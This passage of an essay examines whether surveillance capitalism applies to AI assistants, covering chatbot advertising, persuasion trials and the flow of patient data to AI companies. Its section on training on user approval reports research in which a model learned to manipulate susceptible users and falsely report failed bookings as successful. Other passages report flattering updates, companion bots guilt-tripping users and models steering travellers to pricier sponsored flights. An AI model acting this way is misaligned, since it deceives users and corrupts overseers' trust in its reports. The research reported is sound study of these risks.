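In December 2025 Zuboff told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that artificial intelligence continues surveillance capitalism. She had built her theory on search engines and social networks, which most people use for free while advertisers pay. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, also record a great deal, because they have to receive a message to reply to it. Whether the rest of her theory applies to them depends on what their makers do with the record and who pays for the service.

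### What each source of income rewards

Companies earn money from assistants by charging users, selling advertising, or taking a commission when a user buys something.

| Source of income | Who pays | What the company gains by changing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The user or an employer | More renewals |
| Usage fee | The user or a business, by the amount of text processed | More use, including longer answers |
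| Advertising | The advertiser | More conversations, more talk about things to buy, more clicks |
| Commission | The shop | More purchases, at higher prices |

None of these arrangements pays a company directly for accurate forecasts. A subscription creates the incentive described earlier to retain users, a commission creates the incentive to produce results, and advertising creates both. Under a flat subscription, the company also profits most from subscribers who renew each month but ask very little, because it pays for the computing power behind every answer.

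Suppose a runner asks an assistant which shoes to buy, and the shop pays the assistant's company a 5% commission on each sale. If the assistant honestly recommends an $80 pair, 30% of such runners buy it, and the company earns an average of $1.20 per runner. If the assistant promotes a $160 pair that is no better for them, only 20% buy it, but the company earns an average of $1.60 per runner, 40 cents more than from the honest recommendation.

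If the runner also pays $20 a month and would otherwise stay for another year, the company is risking $240 to earn that 40 cents. It loses money if the bad advice makes more than one runner in 600 cancel.

A user who pays nothing is worth much less. Just before the 2026 holidays, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue from ChatGPT at a rate of $2 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). That is about $1.70 a year per user, so the bad advice would be profitable unless it drove away roughly one runner in four. The average is rough, since it includes subscribers who see no advertisements, and a free user may subscribe later. But the company clearly has more reason to be careful with the subscriber.

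OpenAI has tried commissions. When it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each sale and promised that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. It also said it would rank merchants selling the same product partly by whether they accepted this way of paying. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists e-commerce among OpenAI's sources of revenue. OpenAI's own list in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) includes advertising, subscriptions, business products and usage fees but not commissions, which suggests that revenue from commissions is still small.

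### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements to Americans on 9 February 2026 and now shows them in more than 80 countries. It had over 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see the advertisements, but subscribers to the more expensive plans don't.

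OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier advertisements. Someone looking for recipes may see an advertisement for meal kits. OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and it labels them and separates them from the answer. It doesn't show them to anyone who is under 18, or who its software predicts is under 18, or place them near conversations about health or politics. Users can switch off personalisation and delete their advertising data. Those on the Free plan can also refuse advertisements altogether, but then they get fewer messages a day.

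OpenAI promises to keep conversations "private from advertisers", who receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks. This promise is much like Schmidt's "We don't sell your data". Advertisers don't need to read the conversations, because OpenAI's software matches advertisements to them. OpenAI needs a user's words to answer the user's question, and in Zuboff's terms those words become behavioural surplus when the company also uses them to choose an advertisement.

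The selection works roughly as follows, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for advertisements that match.
2. A language model trained for this job reads several turns of the conversation, works out what the user wants and nominates candidates.
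3. The system runs an auction among the advertisers.
4. The winning advertisement appears with the answer, which a separate system has written.

Since November, some bids for ChatGPT ad space have come through outside companies' software. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now set budgets and place bids through Magnite's and PubMatic's software, while OpenAI's own system keeps control on its side. In Tunuguntla and colleagues' model, a platform earns the most when it knows a great deal about its users and tells bidders very little, which resembles OpenAI's arrangement.

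Outside researchers have checked some of OpenAI's promises. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Emma Lurie and colleagues (2026) created 91 simulated accounts to represent Americans of different incomes and races. In more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT, they collected 3,602 advertisements, about one for every 35 conversations. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product.

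Lurie and colleagues also found that accounts with lower household incomes saw more advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of income, which would compound to a fall of nearly two thirds over $50,000. They couldn't tell whether advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences in the simulated conversations caused this. Their audit also couldn't show whether a sponsor had subtly affected an answer, since that would require comparing the answer with one written when no sponsor was paying.

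### What the other companies do

Meta goes further than OpenAI by using people's conversations with its AI, both spoken and typed, to choose the advertisements they see on its social networks. It has done this since December 2025. Its announcement gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. A ChatGPT user can often guess why an advertisement for meal kits has appeared below a recipe, but the connection is much harder to recognise when the boots appear on Facebook two days after the chat.

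The policy doesn't apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Meta also says it won't use conversations about subjects such as health, political views and sexual orientation for advertising, but the paper notes it's unclear how the company will handle these topics in practice. For example, a conversation about giving up wine could be about health or saving money.

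Google sells advertisements in its AI search results, and Microsoft sells them in its assistant, separately from the answer. Anthropic promises not to put any in conversations with its assistant, Claude, or let advertisers influence Claude's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes these as the companies' official positions in May 2026. Anthropic's share prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Its promise therefore costs it little at present, and it helps the company sell subscriptions.

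Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. The company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Advertising accounted for $2 billion of that, or about 4%. Its annual rate rose to $3 billion, or 6%, after the Cyber Monday sales, but a rate calculated from the busiest shopping days may not last. Advertising supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue and roughly three quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but these shares are for each company as a whole and don't show what their assistants earn.

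A company that sells no advertising may still keep users' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train models on their chats, with the permission switch set to "on" by default. It said that if users agreed, it would keep their chats for up to five years. OpenAI also trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out.

Some conversations also leak to other companies. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their web pages sent out. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifying code to advertising, analytics or social media companies. Three sent Microsoft Clarity readable text from both the prompt and the answer. Clarity lets a website's developers replay what a visitor saw, and developers typically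 install such tools to find faults in their pages. The recorded traffic doesn't show what the recipients did with the text, but few people who confide in a chatbot would expect another company to receive their words.

### What a conversation reveals that a click does not

A click shows that someone was interested in an advertisement, but not why. Communicate Online compares the information different services might have about a traveller. A search may reveal that the person is looking for a hotel, and social network activity may reveal that they like travel. A chatbot conversation may reveal that they are planning a family holiday on a certain budget, dislike long flights and can't decide between two destinations.

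Facts like these improve predictions by separating people whose other records look the same. An assistant can also ask for them, whereas an advertising company has to guess a runner's budget from their phone model and neighbourhood, and may never find out that it guessed wrong. Runners have good reason to tell an assistant truthfully how much they want to spend, because they want useful advice, and they will also correct its mistakes.

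An AI assistant's advantage over a search engine is modest for a simple purchase such as running shoes, but much larger when people don't yet know what they want to buy or haven't thought of buying anything.

Zuboff's idea of radical indifference needs some adjustment for AI assistants. The widow in the earlier example might tell an assistant why she stops at the café, and it would probably reply with some tact. The company's software can now use her reason, even if the company is still indifferent to it.

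An assistant can also act on what it learns. In ordinary online advertising, a platform estimates what someone wants, an advertiser writes the message and a shop makes the sale. A single assistant could work out that a runner's knees hurt, suggest a cushioned shoe, respond to the runner's objection that it costs too much and place the order. Because the runner would have asked for most of this help, they would have little reason to be on guard.

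OpenAI uses one system to choose advertisements and another to write answers. This separation prevents a slow or broken advertising system from delaying replies, as EconoTimes explains. But OpenAI could change this design. Its revenue at the end of November was about 20% below its own expectations, Forlini reports, and it expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the year. It has promised that answers will always be independent of advertising, but it may come under considerable pressure to interpret that promise loosely.

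### Sponsored content inside the answer

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested what might happen if a company mixed advertising into a chatbot's answers. Its 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About 35% of all participants said they could not detect chatbot advertising, and another 30% said it depended, for example on whether they had asked for a recommendation. About half of those shown a "sponsored" icon said they had not noticed it.

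Participants rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements more highly than the others, but many found the practice manipulative once they learned of it. The experiment was small, and much of it relied on people's accounts of what they noticed. Still, half the users missed the icon marking the advertisements, which is a reason not to rely on labels.

People also dislike the idea of advertisements in chatbot answers before they encounter them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people, of whom 31 called such advertisements unacceptable and two called them acceptable, although 27 expected to see them within a year.

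A business can make a model favour a sponsor without training it specially. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The instruction came from the operator, the business that runs a service using the model, and a traveller on an airline-booking site would normally not see it.

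*Just Ask for a Table* also offers a simple defence. A request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, presumably because a table puts the prices side by side. However, this protects only people who suspect they need it, and many participants in the earlier experiment didn't.

The flight test involved no personal data, because the operator told the model what to sell. In Zuboff's account, the power to steer people comes from knowing them, but a company that people trust for advice may be able to steer them without knowing much about them.

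### Political persuasion

Much larger trials of political persuasion support the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants typically rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation, which let the researchers measure its effect.

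Talking to a model changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message written by the same model. Conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on average. A model optimised for persuasion moved them by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after one of the experiments, about two fifths of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that several ways of using participants' personal details typically added less than one point. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made a difference of up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and about 30% of the optimised model's factual claims were wrong.

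An earlier experiment found that personal data made a larger difference. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, sex, politics and a few similar facts, the odds that the opponent would move towards its view were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, it did not do significantly better than a human. Hackenburg and colleagues' trials were far larger and covered many more models, so they are a better guide to how much personal details usually add. But neither team had records comparable to the years of data that Google or Meta keeps on a user.

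These effects are much bigger than those of the feed experiments described earlier. But the participants were paid to discuss an issue on which many probably had no firm opinion. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects in the United States when they tested support for candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar trials in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

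Outside an experiment, a campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) accounted for this and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning. Ordinary campaigning is still much easier to do on a large scale. But a company with a billion weekly users already has people talking to its chatbot. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from political conversations, but a small political slant in the answers themselves could reach more people than any campaign does.

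### Training on users' approval

An assistant may also learn to manipulate people even when nobody pays for a particular result. Companies train models partly on ratings of the models' answers, and a user may approve of an answer because it is helpful or because it is flattering.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied how training on user ratings changes a model's behaviour. Simulated users, for example, talked to a small model about their personal problems or asked it to book a trip, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on the conversations that users had rated highly. In some conversations the model learned to encourage harmful habits such as drug use, because the user wanted to hear that. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

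The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and to manipulate them, but mostly behaved properly with everyone else.

This would make the problem hard for a company to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

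The 2% was a setting in a simulation, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for real users. A milder problem has occurred in a real product, however. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update days after releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

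In the simulation, the model changed its behaviour to please its users even though no advertiser was involved, so the result also applies to companies funded by subscriptions. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found related behaviour in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners and often charge a subscription. They looked at 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In more than a third of these, the chatbot replied with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity in the app after they said goodbye by as much as 14 times. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, did not do this, so a company can evidently avoid it.

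### Paying customers and general skill

Zuboff's extension of her theory depends on users not being customers. The companies' financial accounts are the most obvious evidence against it, because they show that users or their employers are customers again. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in six months from people and businesses that can take their money elsewhere, and about 95% of OpenAI's revenue comes from sources other than advertising.

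A worker whose employer buys the assistant can't cancel the contract. Most people who use ChatGPT also pay nothing, so they are closer to the position Zuboff describes, even though they bring in little of the revenue. Her description fits Meta's use of conversations well, the free version of ChatGPT in part, and a paid assistant without advertising poorly.

Another reason for doubt is that "prediction" means something different in language model training than in Zuboff's theory. A model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large amount of text. Companies then train it further, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical problems or for computer code that works. Predicting that "shoes" will follow "running" doesn't involve estimating whether a particular person will buy a pair. Deleting one runner's conversations before training would hardly change the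 model, whereas a shoe advertiser's forecast for that runner depends on the runner's own record.

Zuboff could reply that AI companies took people's writing for training without asking, much as Google took their search histories. The comparison is fair, and her argument about who decides what others may take applies to both. But the comparison covers only the first step of her theory, taking human experience as raw material. A company that trains a model on people's writing and sells it to programmers has taken that step without selling predictions about anyone or changing anyone's behaviour.

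Advertising also pays for a service people want. In 2026 the American senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors, and a government could go further and limit it for everyone. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to examine the effects of a general limit. Users would see fewer advertisements, but chatbot companies would have less money to spend on the quality of their cheaper plans. In the paper's worked example, the loss of quality outweighs the gain, and some people lose any useful service. The balance depends on how much advertising spoils the service, and the model's measure of that leaves out any harm from advice that users don't know is biased.

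## How patient data reach commercial AI systems

People tell AI assistants a great deal about their health, but conversations are only one source of the medical data that companies use. Suppose the runner from the earlier examples notices an irregular heartbeat and goes to hospital for tests. Data about that heartbeat can reach a commercial AI system by four routes, and the law treats each differently.

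| Route | What the company receives | Who usually pays | What the AI system does | What the patient usually learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital shares records with a technology company | Named records, sometimes a recording of the visit | The hospital | Searches, summarises or writes records | A general privacy notice |
| A hospital or laboratory licenses de-identified records | Many patients' histories without names | Drug companies and AI developers | Learns patterns | Little or nothing |
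| An app or website passes data on | Heart rates, appointments, drug purchases | Advertisers | Predicts who will respond to an advertisement | A privacy policy, which may be wrong |
| The patient consults an AI assistant | Questions, test results, linked records | The user or advertisers | Answers, and may learn from the conversation | The company's own rules |

### Training on many patients and predicting for one

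An AI company can use medical records to learn about patients in general, or to estimate something about one particular patient. Suppose a hospital removes the names from the histories of 40,000 patients who had each been admitted twice in a year, and gives the histories to a developer. Of these patients, 10,000 came back within a month. The developer uses the histories to train a very simple model, which is just a single number, the 25% chance that such a patient will come back within a month. If the developer deleted the record of one patient who came back, the number would be 24.998%.

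The hospital then applies the model to the runner, who has also been admitted twice. The software now needs the runner's identity, because a nurse may want to phone them. It produces a prediction about an identifiable person, who need not have been among the 40,000. That prediction becomes a prediction product in Zuboff's sense if a company computes it for a paying business.

A company that trains AI models on patient data wants many patients, long histories and rare diseases, but has no use for the patients' names. Companies that sell predictions about individuals want recent data on each person, and at least some of their records must be traceable to that person. Their customers also need some way to act on the predictions.

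Training a large language model on patient records can expose a patient, because these models sometimes memorise passages of text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce one person's name, email address and phone number from its training data. This matters most for doctors' free-text notes, which may contain details found in no other record.

Training does not always require a hospital to hand over its records. *Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research* (Muller, van Delden and van Thiel, 2025) describes Hypermarker, a project on high blood pressure that uses data from 11 European countries. Under its federated analysis, each institution analyses its own records and shares the results. Muller and colleagues still worry that research projects often link health data before anyone has settled what the data will be used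 for, which leaves patients with little control over later uses.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In October 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, sent the records of about 1.6 million people to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In *Prismall v Google*, the judges Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) write that the records identified patients and covered five years. A live feed also added a message whenever the hospitals admitted someone, ordered a test or received a result, and some messages included notes written by staff.

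The journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2016 that the data would reveal HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions. *Private by default*, a law article on the reuse of patient data, says most of the data was arguably unnecessary, since the Royal Free said that kidney injury affected about one patient in six. The hospitals could reply that nobody knows in advance which patients will develop the condition, and that doctors need old blood tests to interpret new ones. This is a good reason to include the blood tests of current patients, but not five years of records on everyone.

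DeepMind paid nothing for the records, and the hospitals got the app largely free. The contract also let Google and DeepMind use the data beyond direct patient care, including to develop capabilities that might have commercial value. In November 2015 DeepMind obtained ethical approval for a project to predict kidney injury with machine learning, but according to the companies' evidence it did not pursue it. Streams itself applied a formula that the National Health Service already used. The records therefore seem not to have been used to train AI, although this is the best-known transfer of patient data to an AI company.

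DeepMind later used de-identified records of about 700,000 American veterans to train a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which it could do without knowing who the veterans were. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2019) reported that the model predicted 56% of episodes up to two days ahead, with two false alerts for every correct alert.

The Royal Free's patients were not aware of the transfer, and nobody asked for their consent. The ICO's *Royal Free* statement (2017) concluded that they "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. The regulator required the hospitals to establish a proper legal basis and commission an audit, but did not fine them. The law firm that carried out the audit decided that the hospitals had not breached their duty of confidence, because testing the app could count as part of patient care. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises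 on the use of health records, disagreed.

DeepMind stressed in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the hospitals had stayed in control of the data. It also admitted that it had thought of its work as "technology for clinicians" rather than something patients should help to shape. Nurses had told the company that the Streams app saved them up to two hours a day. The Royal Free stopped using the app for kidney injury in about November 2019 and abandoned it completely by the end of January 2023.

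One patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024. In this type of lawsuit, every member of the group must have a viable claim, including someone whose record contained only trivial facts they had already made public. The appeal judges said they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims.

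### Ascension and the American rules for contractors

In the United States, a hospital can hire a company to work on its patients' records without asking the patients, much as it hires one to send out bills. The main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its privacy rules cover health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle records for them, which the law calls business associates. The American Medical Association's *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data* explains that a hospital can give a business associate identifiable records if it uses them only for certain purposes and protects them.

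Google signed such an agreement in August 2018 with Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain. The Wall Street Journal revealed the work, known as Project Nightingale, in November 2019. The project gave Google access to tens of millions of patients' names, test results, diagnoses and hospital histories, according to Engadget's *Google's patient data project 'Nightingale' is under investigation* (2019). Ascension had reportedly not told patients or doctors. The Journal also reported that Google hoped to build software to predict treatment outcomes.

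Google (2019) told American senators that Ascension was testing a tool that let doctors search records scattered across several systems. Google said that it was not paying for the data, would not use it for advertising and could not combine it with anyone's search or location history. It also said that it had built the tool's models earlier from other data, without Ascension's records. Some Google employees could see patients' records, but Ascension had to approve each employee.

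If these answers are accurate, Google was a contractor for a paying hospital, and the records were not behavioural surplus. Google used identifiable records to serve Ascension's doctors but did not train the search tool's models on them. It defended the lack of an opt-out by arguing that doctors would otherwise have to look for patients in several systems. That is a fair argument about where a hospital keeps its records, but it wouldn't justify using them for anything else.

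No outside party has publicly confirmed Google's account. The federal health department opened an inquiry in 2019, but Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Google Health shutting down, most employees scattered to other divisions* found no published result. The journalist Todd Feathers asked the department for the documents in July 2021, and the last status posted with his request, *Project Nightingale investigation documents* (Feathers, 2021), was "In Process". The search tool became Care Studio, which Google tested with more of Ascension's clinicians. Google broke up its health division in 2021.

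### Automated note-taking

Many clinics now use similar contracts for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Microsoft and Abridge, an American start-up, are among the sellers. Hospitals pay for the software, usually so that doctors spend less time typing. The Permanente Medical Group, which employs doctors in California, reported in 2025 that its doctors had used such a tool in 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks and saved an estimated 15,700 hours.

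The software also creates a record that didn't exist before. A doctor might once have written "irregular heartbeat, drinks moderately", but the software receives everything the runner said about drinking. Under HIPAA, the seller may use the recording to serve the hospital. If the contract allows it, the seller may also de-identify the material and keep it to improve its products, so a recording made for one patient's care can later help train a model.

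Whether patients are asked for consent depends partly on state law and partly on the clinic. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, for recording his appointment with Abridge's software without permission. He claimed that his medical notes included a false statement that he had consented. If he is right, the software's standard wording produced false evidence of consent, which would be worse than forgetting to ask.

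### When a record counts as de-identified

HIPAA stops protecting a record once a hospital has de-identified it. The hospital may then sell it without telling the patient. The law offers two ways to do this:

1. Under the safe harbour standard, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, most geographical details smaller than a state, and all dates more exact than the year. The hospital must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains.
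2. Under the expert determination standard, a qualified person concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the reasons. The expert must consider what other information the likely recipient could reasonably obtain. The rule sets no numerical limit.

HIPAA also recognises a "limited data set", which omits names and other direct identifiers but may keep exact dates. The law does not treat this data as de-identified, but a hospital may share it for research under a contract that forbids the recipient from identifying anyone.

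These distinctions were central to *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), a lawsuit against Google and the University of Chicago in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. According to the court, the university gave Google the records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Google wanted to train models to predict readmissions and other medical events. The records contained diagnoses, prescriptions, dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. The researchers called the records "de-identified" in their published article, but the contract called them a "Limited Data Set".

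The contract also defined a "Trained Model" as what Google produced from the patients' records, and "Predictions" as what the model computed from any set of data. The university received a perpetual licence to use both for its own non-commercial research. Google applied for a patent on a system that would show doctors a patient's past and predicted medical events.

Matt Dinerstein, who was in the hospital twice in June 2015, had received two documents. In one, patients agreed that researchers might use their information, that the research might have commercial value, and that they would "not be entitled to any compensation". In the other, the university promised to get written permission before selling medical information. Dinerstein argued that the university had broken its promises, and that Google could identify him by comparing the dates in his record with his phone's location history.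 He did not claim that Google had done so, and its contract with the university forbade it.

Exact dates of admission and discharge can make a patient's record easy to single out, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a hospital admits 80 adults a day, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 60 years. If someone knows a patient's sex, age and year of admission, about 243 other patients that year will fit the same description. If they know the exact day of admission, the expected number of other matches is 79 × 1/2 × 1/60, or about 0.66. If they also know the day of discharge, which the patient shares with one in five of those admitted on the same day, the expected number falls to 0.13, which means an 88% chance that only one record fits.

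A phone's location data can supply both dates, so the same records could be fairly safe with a small laboratory but much less safe with Google.

The federal appeals court ended the case in July 2023, as summarised in Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). It held that Dinerstein had no standing to sue because he had not shown a concrete injury. The court found the risk that Google would identify him too speculative, and said a broken promise was not enough without further harm. Like the British case, it ended before anyone had to prove how well the companies had protected patients.

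### How often people can be identified

Researchers have identified large shares of supposedly anonymous patients. Murdoch (2021), in *Privacy and artificial intelligence*, cites a study by Liangyuan Na and colleagues that matched 85.6% of adults and 69.8% of children in a survey of physical activity. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had other activity data from the same people and knew who they were, which might be true of the maker of a running app but not of a stranger.

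Dinerstein's complaint cited a study by Latanya Sweeney, who searched Washington State hospital records for 81 people whose accidents or illnesses had been in the newspapers and matched 43% of them. Her study shows that a little outside knowledge can be enough to find someone, but not that she could have named 43% of all the patients in the state.

A drug company studying a treatment gains nothing from learning patients' names, and its contract usually forbids it to try. The greater risk of identification comes from thieves and from recipients that already hold other data about the same people. Longer, more detailed histories make a better model but make patients easier to identify, so the incentive to improve training data works against anonymity.

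### The business of licensing records

Tempus, an American company founded in 2015, sequences the genes of cancer patients' tumours for their doctors. It combines the results with clinical records, removes the identifiers and licenses the data to drug companies. According to the company's preliminary figures, its revenue in 2025 was about $1.27 billion. Diagnostic tests brought in $955 million, and data and related software brought in $316 million, about 31% more than in 2024. Tempus can therefore earn money from the same tumour twice, usually from an insurer for the test and later from a drug company for the data.

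In April 2025 AstraZeneca and Pathos, a drug developer, agreed to pay Tempus $200 million for data and for help building a large AI model of cancer. The model is meant to help them find and develop drugs. They are buying patterns across many patients rather than predictions about individual patients.

American hospital groups own the data company Truveta. About 30 of them supply it with de-identified records covering more than 120 million patients, and Truveta sells access to researchers and drug companies. In January 2025 it raised $320 million, including $119.5 million from the drug company Regeneron, and announced a plan to add genetic data from up to ten million volunteers. The hospitals benefit as shareholders. Patients receive no payment, though some may eventually benefit from better drugs.

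Patients normally get no specific notice when a hospital shares their de-identified records with a commercial AI company, because HIPAA doesn't require it. This is the clearest medical example of the problem Zuboff describes with decision rights, since the hospital makes the decision even though the patient might well have agreed and may suffer no harm.

The European Union has chosen a more public system for reusing records, the European Health Data Space. The law creating it, in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and many other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes, including research and training AI systems. A company will apply to a public body for a permit, then analyse the data inside a secure system from which it can't take individual records. The law forbids companies to identify patients or to use the data to target advertisements or set insurance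 premiums. Patients will be able to opt out, with some exceptions for important public purposes.

Most of these rules will apply only from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from 2031. Under the law, a public body decides who may use patients' records, which comes close to the collective governance that Viljoen proposes. Companies can still profit from the records.

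### Apps and websites that HIPAA misses

HIPAA protects information according to who holds it. The law applies when a hospital measures a runner's heart rate, but usually not when the runner's own watch sends the same measurement to an app. Kukafka (2019) pointed out this gap for connected devices in *Digital Health Consumers on the Road to the Future* and asked whether their makers owe people the same security as hospitals do.

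According to the Federal Trade Commission, GoodRx, an American company that offers discounts on prescription drugs, told Facebook, Google and other companies about its users' medicines and health conditions after promising not to. In 2019 it uploaded the contact details of people who had bought particular drugs, including drugs for heart disease, so that Facebook could find their profiles and show them advertisements. GoodRx was paying for the advertisements, and it had to supply identifiable data because Facebook could not have found these people from a de-identified list.

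GoodRx agreed in 2023 to pay $1.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, in the first case under the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule. The 2009 rule covers many apps that hold personal health records outside HIPAA. Such an app must tell its users and the commission when someone obtains users' identifiable data without their permission. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 made clear that a breach includes the company's own unauthorised sharing, as well as theft by hackers. But the rule doesn't limit what a company may do with the data once a user has agreed.

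Private lawsuits have sometimes gone further. Flo, a period-tracking app, contained software that sent information about its users to Meta and Google. In August 2025 a California jury found that Meta had violated a state law against eavesdropping. Google and Flo had agreed to pay $56 million between them to settle the same claims. The jury applied a 1967 law written with telephones in mind because no modern American privacy law fit the case as well.

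Hospitals' websites can leak data too. Ari Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that 98.6% of American hospitals' home pages sent data to at least one outside company. A visit to a home page reveals little, but a tracker on an appointment page may show that someone is seeing a heart specialist. In 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, notified 13.4 million people that its websites and apps might have sent their data to companies such as Google and Microsoft.

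The federal health department had warned hospitals in 2022 that HIPAA could apply to such trackers, even on pages that anyone can read without logging in. In June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the part of this guidance about public pages. A hospital can't tell from a visit alone whether someone is looking up their own illness or writing a school essay, the judge reasoned, but an advertising system can still profit from guessing.

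Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers much of the health data that HIPAA doesn't. A company needs consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide a service the person asked for, and separate consent to share it. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation. The act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, so the running app's guess that someone has a heart condition would count. People can sue under the act, and the first such case, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps. The act exempts records that HIPAA already protects and data that meets the act's own standard for de-identification, so most of the licensing business falls outside it.

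### What patients give to AI assistants

More than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT for health advice in January 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). In a 2018 survey cited by Murdoch, only 11% of American adults were willing to share health data with technology companies, while 72% would share it with doctors. People may have become more trusting since then, but someone worried about a test result may also care more about getting an answer than about who receives the question.

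OpenAI first offered a way to link medical records to ChatGPT in January 2026. It obtains the records through a data company called b.well. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space for health conversations. A critic quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* said the separation from ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI was moving into advertising.

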